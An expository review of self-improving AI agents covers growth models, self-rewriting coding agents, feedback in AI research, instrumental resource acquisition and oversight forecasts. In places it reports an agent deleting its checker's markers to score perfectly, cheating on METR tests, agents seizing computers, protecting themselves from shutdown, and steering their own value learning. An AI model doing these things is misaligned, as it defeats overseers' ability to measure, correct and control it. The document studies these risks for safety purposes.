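Here *I* is the agent's capability, *C* is its computing power, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they grow. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much progress depends on existing capability rather than computing power. The exponent *c* sets how much faster a more capable agent acquires computing power. If *c* is 0.5, an agent four times as capable acquires it twice as fast.

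To find how capability grows, we can try a solution in which *I* is proportional to t^p and *C* to t^q. The growth rate of t^p is proportional to t^(p−1), so the powers of *t* on both sides match if

p − 1 = αp + (1 − α)q and q − 1 = cp

Solving these gives *p* = (2 − *α*) / ((1 − *α*)(1 − *c*)). This is positive only if *c* is below 1, in which case capability grows as a power of time. With *α* and *c* both 0.5, *p* is 6 and *q* is 4.

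If *c* is 1, I = C = eᵗ satisfies both equations, so growth is exponential. If *c* is above 1, the solution has the form (T − t)^(−p), where *T* is a fixed date and p = (2 − α) / ((1 − α)(c − 1)), so capability becomes infinite at *T*. The table compares the three cases for α = 0.5.

| *c* | Capability grows in proportion to | Time for each doubling of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | t⁶ | 12% longer than the one before |
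| 1 | eᵗ | always the same |
| 1.5 | (T − t)^(−6) | 11% shorter than the one before |

If *c* is 1.5 and one doubling takes a year, that doubling and all the later ones together take about 9.2 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying before then. To distinguish the three cases after only two or three doublings, someone would need to measure the length of those doublings to within a few percent.

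The critical value of 1 depends on the assumption that the two exponents in the first equation add up to 1, so that doubling both capability and computing power doubles the rate of progress. If progress gets harder as an agent improves, the exponents may add up to less than 1. With exponents *a* and *b* instead of α and 1 − α, the same derivation shows that divergence requires a + bc > 1. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, *c* has to exceed 1.4.

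Nobody has measured these parameters reliably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing estimates for AI research. An attempt to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power, which would help determine α, was inconclusive. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010, but this doesn't determine *c*, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, and investors may be paying for capability they expect in the future.

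### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Experiments with coding agents test compounding on a small scale. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a positive recursive gain as a system helping build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or achieves more with the same resources. A higher test score alone doesn't meet this definition, since the new version may be no better at making improvements.

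*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The researchers' system then tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even if the score is no higher. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, by contrast, requires proof that a change is an improvement.

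When choosing which stored version to modify next, the system favors those with high scores and few descendants, but it gives every version some chance, so it can build on a version that scored lower than its parent. The line of versions that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, includes two such versions. A rule that rejected every change that immediately lowered the score would have cut off this line.

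After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the program around it, such as more precise file editing and making several attempts before choosing one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and using the language model cost a significant amount of money.

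The Polyglot results also show how choosing the best of many candidates exaggerates a gain. The score rose 24 points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 tasks used to select versions, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, although the original agent scored about the same on both. Some versions score well partly by luck, and choosing the highest score tends to favor them. An owner should measure the gain again on new tasks before paying for the upgrade.

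The value of the same rewrite also depends on the language model. The rewritten program raised SWE-bench success from 23% to 33% with o3-mini and from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the one developed on Polyglot. But the program developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, so results on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to another.

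Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying system kept improving. This is some evidence of recursive gain, because the later agents seem to have been better at finding improvements. But the method for choosing which version to modify never changed, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

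### Estimating a version's promise from its descendants

A version with a high score isn't necessarily the best one to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the scores used by earlier systems correlated only weakly with long-term improvement. They instead estimate a version's promise from the results of the version and all its descendants, a group they call a clade:

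promise = tests passed in the clade / (tests passed + tests failed in the clade)

Suppose version A passed 12 of 20 tests, and its two descendants passed 5 of 20 each. Version B passed 8 of 20, and its two descendants passed 12 and 13. A has the better score, 0.60 against 0.40. But estimated promise pools a version's results with its descendants', which gives A 22/60, or 0.37, and B 33/60, or 0.55. The search will therefore usually build on B.

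For each version, the search draws a random number from a range around its estimate and then modifies the version with the highest number. The range is wide for a version with few test results, so an untested version can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the most promising versions.

The search must also choose between creating another version and testing the existing ones. It creates one when N^α is at least the number of versions, where *N* is the number of tests so far and α here is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, the search needs 47 test results before it adds an eleventh version and over 2,100 before it adds a hundred-and-first. Earlier systems tested every new version on many tasks straight away, but this search tests one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a version that keeps failing.

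Wang and colleagues' system found better agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot than two earlier systems, including Zhang and colleagues', while using less processor time (2.38 times less on SWE-bench). An agent it developed with the small model GPT-5 mini also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark when run on GPT-5. The estimate is useful, but it is an average over existing descendants, and the search needs the expected score of the best descendant it will ever find.

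Wang and colleagues prove that knowing that quantity exactly would be enough to reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that every self-modification uses exactly one unit, and that only the final agent's score matters. The theorem therefore doesn't help an owner decide how much to spend on the search.

Later work improves the changes themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with another version's. If one version passed and the other failed, the comparison can help locate the fault. On Polyglot, this raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The resulting program scored 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Further changes can add little to this score, even if they would make the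 agent better at harder work.

Liu and colleagues also use a simplified model that shows why early improvements can look worthless. An agent has *L* components, *d* of which are faulty, and a task succeeds only if all of the *k* components it needs work. The chance of success is approximately

((L − d) / L)ᵏ

With 20 components and five per task, repairing one of ten faulty components raises the success rate from 3.1% to 5.0%, and repairing the last faulty one raises it from 77% to 100%. If each repair costs the equivalent of 5 points of success rate, an agent that looks only one repair ahead will never start, even though all ten repairs together would gain 97 points at a cost equivalent to 50.

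### Feedback in AI research

At AI companies, researchers use AI systems to help develop the next systems. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They describe the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 2%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

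- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- the elasticity of research effort to AI capability
- the elasticity of capability to better algorithms

They take the return to research as 1, because both the efficiency of training algorithms and the resources used for research roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last number as 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

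There is almost no direct evidence on the middle number, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. The true figure is probably lower, since the staff very likely overestimated the speedup and human work is only one part of research.

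Other plausible numbers lead to different conclusions. The "required" column follows from the formula, and the last column divides the reported speedup over the same 16 points.

| Assumptions | Required per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, fourfold speedup | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, fourfold speedup | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, twofold speedup | 15% | 4% |

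Both alternatives come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. One researcher estimated that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training, and technical workers in a METR survey reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation therefore can't show whether the feedback is self-sustaining. It also averages over 16 points, although later points may have added more than earlier ones. If the speedup was 1.5 after eight points and 4 after all 16, each of the last eight added about 12%.

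Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle number, as γ × S, where *S* is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies. Existing estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running models for the estimate to reach 15%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on *S*, but it is rising fast at OpenAI. They cite the company's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

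They also cite two of Anthropic's own measures. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 beat them half the time. Both suggest that AI is contributing more to research, but neither measures the resulting progress. For example, engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many useful discoveries.

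Even feedback below the threshold matters for a forecast. In the same model, if outside inputs grow steadily, feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1 / (1 − product). A product of 0.56 would make this growth about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, and a product of 0.9 would make it ten times as fast.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, and no improvement to that part could cut it by more than 50%. Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* = 10, raising *A*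 from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing unless *T* also increases.

Revenue from more capable systems could pay for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) includes this feedback along with feedback between areas of research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when companies will achieve that.

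Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to linear. It accepts that models will become central to AI development, but argues that adding agents and computing power increases repetition and wasted work. In the compounding model, such losses would reduce the exponents. Two members of Cunningham's group, writing about their paper for METR (2026), don't find any of the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

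*From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. An owner who sees improvements arriving more often should therefore still check what each one costs.

### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

A self-improving agent also has to consider whether the improved version will pursue the same goals. The coding agents above offer no evidence on whether an agent would choose to improve itself, because researchers built them to keep producing new versions. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. An AI could worry, as people do, that a more capable AI with different goals could harm it.

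Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and builds a better version of itself. If the successor gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal. Giving both the same measure of success doesn't solve the problem, because an AI may learn a goal that only correlated with success in training. If the original learned to value bending metal into clips and the successor learned to value casting them, the successor could make more clips and still fail by the original's standard.

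Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI would struggle to check its successor for this mistake, because learned goals are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet fully interpret.

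According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. He thinks AI systems will most likely recognize the risk first and solve the problem of shared goals last, in which case they would delay self-improvement, possibly for a long time. If they learned to preserve their goals first, they would have no reason to wait. That could still be dangerous for people, because the goals they preserved might be harmful.

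The argument is much weaker for upgrades that only add hardware. A faster processor can run the same program with the same goals, so the agent has little reason to expect its successor to disagree with it. Salib accepts that this kind of self-improvement is relatively low-risk, but replies that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a very large increase in speed could lead to new goals. However, an agent that can rent processors doesn't need a factory, and doubling its speed is a much smaller change than he describes. The risk is greater if the agent keeps learning and uses the extra capacity to change its own program.

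It is less clear whether an agent would benefit from copying itself. Salib points out that if the agent's goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", an exact copy will want to bend the metal itself rather than leave it to the original. The agent could reduce this risk by giving each copy one short task and then deleting the copy. It could also test small changes on a copy before adopting them, although a copy with different goals might hide those goals during the test.

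An agent can include the risk of changed goals in its decision. Let *p* be the probability that an upgrade changes its goals, and suppose that the resulting future would be worth nothing by its present standard. Then

gain = (1 − p) × value with the upgrade − value without it − cost

If the parcel agent's value is 4 now and would be 6 after an upgrade that costs 0.5, the upgrade is worthwhile if the risk *p* is below 25%. A 1% risk from new hardware gives an expected gain of 1.44, while a 30% risk from retraining gives an expected loss of 0.3. Salib's argument therefore doesn't rule out self-improvement in general. An agent that expects its operators to shut it down might accept a much higher risk because it has less to lose.

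The agent can't easily learn *p* from its own history. A self-modeling agent uses a recent version of its utility function to calculate the observed values of past upgrades. If an upgrade changed that function, the agent would judge the upgrade by its new goals and might record a failure as a success.

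## What the prediction means for safety

An agent that has learned that extra resources raise its utility has a reason to acquire them, whatever its goal, as Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. A parcel sorter and a theorem prover have very different goals, but both do better with more processors and so have a reason to obtain them. Hibbard adds that an agent may take resources from people or other agents, and that even an agent that only wants to win at chess might dismantle the world for material to enlarge itself.

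### When the incentive applies

The argument holds only if more resources would still raise the agent's utility, and by more than acquiring them lowers it. It also requires that taking the resources from others doesn't lower the agent's utility by more than the agent gains.

How much computing power an agent has reason to acquire depends heavily on the price. The agent that rented computing power had a daily utility of 1 − 0.6 × C^(−0.3), and at a price of 0.05 per unit it did best with 2.7 units. If it could use other people's computers for free, every further unit would bring some gain. Going from 2.7 units to 100 would raise its daily utility by 0.29, and going to 1,000 would raise it by 0.37.

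A fixed penalty may not stop this agent from taking computers from their owners. Suppose its utility falls by 0.3 per day if it takes any. Taking enough to reach 100 units would then lower its utility overall, but taking enough to reach 1,000 would raise it. A penalty of 0.05 for each unit taken works better, because the agent has no reason to go beyond 2.7 units.

Omohundro described resource acquisition and self-protection as basic drives. Hibbard calls them unintended instrumental actions, because an agent chooses them only if they increase its expected utility. If people prefer a future in which agents don't take their resources, a utility function can express that preference. Hibbard warns designers against building automatic expansion into an agent's program, because such an agent would keep expanding even when its utility function counted the harm to people.

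An agent can also have an incentive to limit what others can do. In 1980, Hibbard wrote a program for the board game Othello that learned how much weight to give various features of a position. It improved greatly when he added, as a feature, the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves left.

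A utility function with a maximum weakens the incentive to acquire resources. Suppose the parcel agent's utility is the share of parcels that arrive on time, which is already 0.99. With γ = 0.9, perfect delivery from now on would add only 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 to its value, so it should refuse any upgrade if obtaining it would reduce that value by more than 0.1.

An agent whose utility is at its maximum still has a reason to protect itself. Suppose it gets a utility of 1 at every step but has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. With γ = 0.9, its value is 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17 instead of 10, so removing the risk is worth 0.83. With γ = 0.99, its value is about 50 instead of 100, so it would give up a lot of utility for backup computers. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may care only about survival if it has replaced its utility function with one that always returns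 the maximum.

### Competing for computing power

Rivals can make the incentive much stronger. In Hibbard's matching-pennies experiments, one player usually ended up with all the table space. Hibbard first reported these experiments in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), along with a proof about players with enormous computing power.

In the proof, the predictor wins a round by matching the other player's choice, and the evader wins by choosing differently. A predictor with enough computing power can run every program up to a certain length and discard those that don't reproduce the evader's past choices. It then copies the next choice of the first program that remains. If the evader's program stays within a known limit on computing time, the predictor will win every round from some point on. An evader with enough computing power can use the same method to predict the predictor's choice,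 then choose the opposite.

In the experiments with lookup tables, each win also made the next one more likely. But even an advantage that stays constant can be decisive. Suppose two players start with 20 units of memory each, the winner of each round takes one unit from the loser, and one player wins 52% of the rounds. That player will end up with all 40 units about 83% of the time. A forecast of only the next round would greatly underestimate the value of this small advantage.

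Hibbard found that more frequent random choices made the game stable, so neither player could keep all the table space. A player that has lost its whole table normally gives the same default answer every time, which its opponent can easily predict. If the player chooses at random in a fifth of the rounds, it wins at least a tenth of all rounds on average, and each win gives it back some space. But computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula, and a powerful enough opponent could learn it.

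These results come from one game and two simple learning methods. In most markets, unlike in the game, the winner of a sale doesn't receive its competitor's computers. Hibbard nevertheless sees similar contests in finance, war and politics, and worries that AI will give control to a small group of people. He suggests that such contests could explain part of the growth in income inequality, but the experiments don't test this.

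### When the measured score and the intended result separate

More resources can also make an agent better at raising a proxy utility without improving the result its designers want. Suppose an agent chooses among actions using a score that contains errors. With more computing power, it can compare more actions, including more whose scores are too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, a program that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

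One of their methods uses run-time compute directly. The language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score approximately follows

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here *d* measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the *d* inside the brackets with its logarithm. The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, in which the proxy score equals *d*.

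| Answers compared | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 2.71 | 0.51 |

A developer who fitted a curve to the proxy scores for up to 64 answers could predict the proxy score for 4,096 answers almost perfectly, but would see no sign that the true score was about to fall by more than a third.

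A developer can predict the turning point by measuring the true score in a few cases. The true score divided by *d* is 0.76 with four answers and 0.59 with 16. In this formula, the ratio falls linearly with *d*, so these two values are enough to calculate that the true score peaks at about 43 answers. Real measurements would be noisy, so the developer would need more of them, but they could all come from small budgets.

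More recent systems have raised their scores by interfering with the measurement. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked their self-rewriting coding agent to stop claiming that it had used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is another example. If a more capable agent also finds more ways to cheat, a curve that counts cheating as success will rise partly because of the extra cheating.

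Preserving the agent's goals doesn't solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues note that protection against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad.

### Raising value by changing people

Hibbard bases utility on a model of human values, which gives an agent another way to raise its score. The agent could make existing people easier to please, or create new people who are easily pleased.

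The designers have to decide whose values count. If the agent judges each past action by people's values just before that action, it can learn how values develop over time, but it can also learn that influencing people pays. Judging every action by people's values on a single date would avoid this, but the agent would then have a reason to stop its designers from updating the date. Hibbard therefore uses the values from just before each action and adds a test. For an action at step *i* and every later step *n* on record, including step *i* itself, the agent calculates

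δ(n) = value of what followed, by people's values at step *n* − value of what followed, by people's values just before the action

Both terms cover the same events and use the same weights and the same environment model, so only a change in people's values can make them differ. If δ is positive, people have become easier to please. Hibbard offers three possible conditions, and the designers have to choose one:

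1. δ(n) is never above zero.
2. The sum of all δ(n) is at most zero.
3. The sum of (n − i + 1) × δ(n) is at most zero, so later steps have more weight.

If an action fails the chosen condition, the agent records the action's observed value as 0. The table applies the conditions to four invented actions by the parcel agent, with five steps on record. The numbers in brackets are the sums for the second and third conditions.

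| Effect on customers | δ at each step | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service makes them expect more | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3 | Passes | Passes (−0.9) | Passes (−3.2) |
| A gift pleases them, but the effect wears off | 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.2, −0.4 | Fails | Fails (0.9) | Passes (−0.8) |
| Late parcels annoy them, then they get used to it | −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.5 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Fails (2.5) |
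| The agent persuades them that lateness doesn't matter | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | Fails | Fails (6.0) | Fails (20.5) |

The third action meets all three conditions during its first three steps. As with upgrades whose benefits come late, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a short record.

The test also can't separate the agent's influence from other causes. If a holiday puts all the customers in a good mood, δ may rise for every action the agent took shortly before the holiday. The strictest condition would assign 0 to all of those actions, including ordinary deliveries. The test might also penalize an agent that taught people something useful, if they valued the same events more highly afterwards. Hibbard expects education and less poverty to change human values for the better. An agent could also change people's values in harmful ways and still pass the test, as long as the people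 became harder to please.

Even a perfect test of past actions wouldn't guarantee good behavior in the future. The agent has to generalize from the actions that received a value of 0 to new ones of the same kind. An upgrade makes this harder, because a more capable agent may find ways of influencing people that are unlike any in its record.

Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will never corrupt human values. He proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it, which gives statistical confidence. If designers observe 300 independent decisions in which the agent could have manipulated someone but didn't, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% per decision. That still allows for up to about 100 expected failures over the next 10,000 such decisions. The estimate applies only to the version of the agent they tested.

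### Agents that influence what they learn

Armstrong (2015) examines a related problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent that learns its values from people already has some values, which can give it a reason to influence what it learns. It might avoid a question, ask it when people are tired, or phrase it to get a convenient answer.

In his example, an agent considers it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which it should value. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer.

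A badly designed agent judges both outcomes of asking by its current, divided values. Asking is then worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so it doesn't ask. A better-designed agent judges each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer. For that agent, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

The better design can still fail if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values divided and is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

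Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign, on average, to any set of values. If the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", it has to value cake now, and it gains nothing from staying silent. The rule also has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, or the agent could still avoid statements that mix facts and values, such as "the right option is the harder one".

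Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that fully pursues one utility function before an approved change and another afterwards. It gains no utility from causing or preventing the change. Such an agent suits an overseer who wants to correct it, but the overseer still has to specify which changes count as approved.

Armstrong's rule removes the agent's reason to steer what it learns about values, while Hibbard's δ is meant to detect changes in the people the agent learns from. An agent that obeyed Armstrong's rule could still learn from people whose values it had altered for some other reason.

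### Capacity that outgrows the evidence

An upgrade can also weaken an agent's ability to learn from correction. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies an agent that learns a rule from examples and can rewrite the family of rules it chooses from.

The paper measures the capacity of a family of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "delay every parcel heavier than *x*" have a capacity of 1. For a single parcel, *x* can be set to give either answer, but no value of *x* delays only the lighter of two parcels. A family with a capacity of 100 can fit any answers to some set of 100 cases, even random answers, so a perfect fit to those cases gives no assurance about the next one.

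The main theorem states that the agent can learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever situations it meets, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by rewriting itself has limited capacity. If its utility rewards extra capacity, the agent may keep accepting rewrites that fit the existing examples equally well, until no number of examples is enough for it to learn reliably.

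The proposed safeguard has two gates. The first accepts a rewrite only if

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

where both errors come from a separate set of test examples, ε is the margin of error for that set, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The second gate keeps all rewrites within a capacity limit that someone fixes before seeing the test examples.

If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the gates accept a rewrite only if it lowers the measured error by at least 0.08. With high probability, each accepted rewrite lowers the true error by at least 0.02, so if the agent starts with an error of 0.30 and the best possible rule within the capacity limit has an error of 0.10, the gates will accept at most ten rewrites. Quadrupling the capacity limit requires roughly four times as many test examples for the same margin of error.

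The agent may have a reason to weaken the gates, so it must not be able to. The designers can make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside the agent, or add another gate that controls changes to them. The last option leads to a regress, because the new gate needs protection too, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully solve this problem.

The risk comes from using faster hardware to run a larger family of rules, not from the faster hardware alone. Moving the same program to another general-purpose computer changes how long learning takes, but changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Reducing an agent's memory to a small fixed amount can destroy its ability to learn.

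The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, and losing it doesn't mean the agent will fail. Large neural networks often do well on new cases even though they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. Any real computer also has finite memory, so the practical question is whether there is enough data for the agent's capacity.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this conflict, known as the utility–learning tension, to safety training. Human feedback and written principles work only if an agent generalizes from a finite number of corrections. An agent may therefore behave well today even though it has become harder to correct. The paper argues for this without experiments, but an overseer could test it by giving the old and new versions of an upgraded agent the same 50 corrections. If the old version handled 90% of similar new cases correctly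 and the new one only 60%, the upgrade would have made the agent harder to correct.

### Small errors and repeated rewriting

An agent can also lose value through rewrites that seem harmless when it makes them. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee applies to agents that always choose the best action, and Tětek and colleagues calculate how much an imperfect agent could lose. Suppose that its choices at the start are at most ε worse than the best possible, measured in discounted value. After it has had the chance to rewrite itself at every step until step *t*, the future value it could lose from then on is, on average, at most

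min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts as about 0.01 at the start, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could accept a rewrite that causes this loss. By step 67, the possible loss reaches 10, the maximum possible value.

Making the agent more accurate only delays the worst case. If an upgrade reduces ε from 0.01 to 0.001, the worst case arrives about 22 steps later. A larger discount factor delays it more. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum.

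An agent that always finds the best action according to a slightly wrong utility function doesn't deteriorate through self-modification. If the function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. If its predicted probabilities are off by 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Improving the agent's environment model therefore reduces a bounded loss, while the growing loss comes from errors in choosing actions.

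Tětek and colleagues present these figures as worst cases. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that no human operators correct it. Regular outside checks could stop the losses from accumulating, as long as they measured the agent against its original goals.

### Forecasts for overseers

Before a larger training run starts, an AI developer's safety staff may need to know what it will produce. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used effective compute for this purpose. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold safety margin before a model reached a dangerous level of capability. The version in force during 2025 kept a fourfold increase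 as one of the triggers for a full assessment. It also called for staff to forecast informally whether further improvements would change the results before the next round of tests.

The 2025 version also included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it if it could bring about two years of progress in one year, measured at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so the threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a year.

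This criterion measures the speed of progress, which depends on the supply of computing power and on what a model can do. Suppose that half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better algorithms, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. Algorithmic progress would then have to be three times as fast to make total progress twice as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of feedback in AI research, that requires a product of about 0.67. Their rough estimate of 0.56 would make total progress about 1.6 times as fast in the long run. Progress could therefore double in speed well before the feedback became self-sustaining, which requires a product above 1.

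Underestimating how fast a dangerous ability grows with compute can lead a developer to test too late. Suppose a model scores 38 on a test of that ability, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 50. If the score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the model will reach 50 after a 16-fold increase. If it rises by 20 points, a fourfold increase is enough. A developer who relied on the lower estimate and waited for an eightfold increase before testing again would find a score of 56, already above the threshold.

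A buyer has more reason to fear a forecast that is too high, and an overseer one that is too low. Zheng and colleagues' forecasts for two games were about a fifth too high, which could lead a buyer to pay too much for a larger run. For an overseer, the same error would only have meant taking precautions early. Suppose missing a dangerous ability would do 200 times as much damage as an extra test costs. The test is then worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent such a miss is above 0.5%. Even if the developer's 95% range for the score lies entirely below the threshold, there may be a 2.5% chance that the true score is above that range, so the range alone can't justify skipping the test.

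A safety test has to give the agent enough resources, since some abilities, such as completing AISI's simulated network attack, appear only with a large budget. Users may also improve an agent's tools after its release, so a test with worse tools can underestimate what the agent will be able to do.

Hibbard proposes testing an agent in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one. One system first learns a model of the world without acting in it. The proposed agent then runs inside this model, and people examine the results only after the simulation has finished, so that the agent can't communicate with them while it runs. They could see, for example, whether it gained computing power by renting it or by taking it from others. The simulation is meant to show what kind of world the agent would try to bring about, though Hibbard doesn't expect it to predict the real future accurately.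 Because the system must run both the agent and its simulated world, each upgrade to the agent increases the computing power the test needs.
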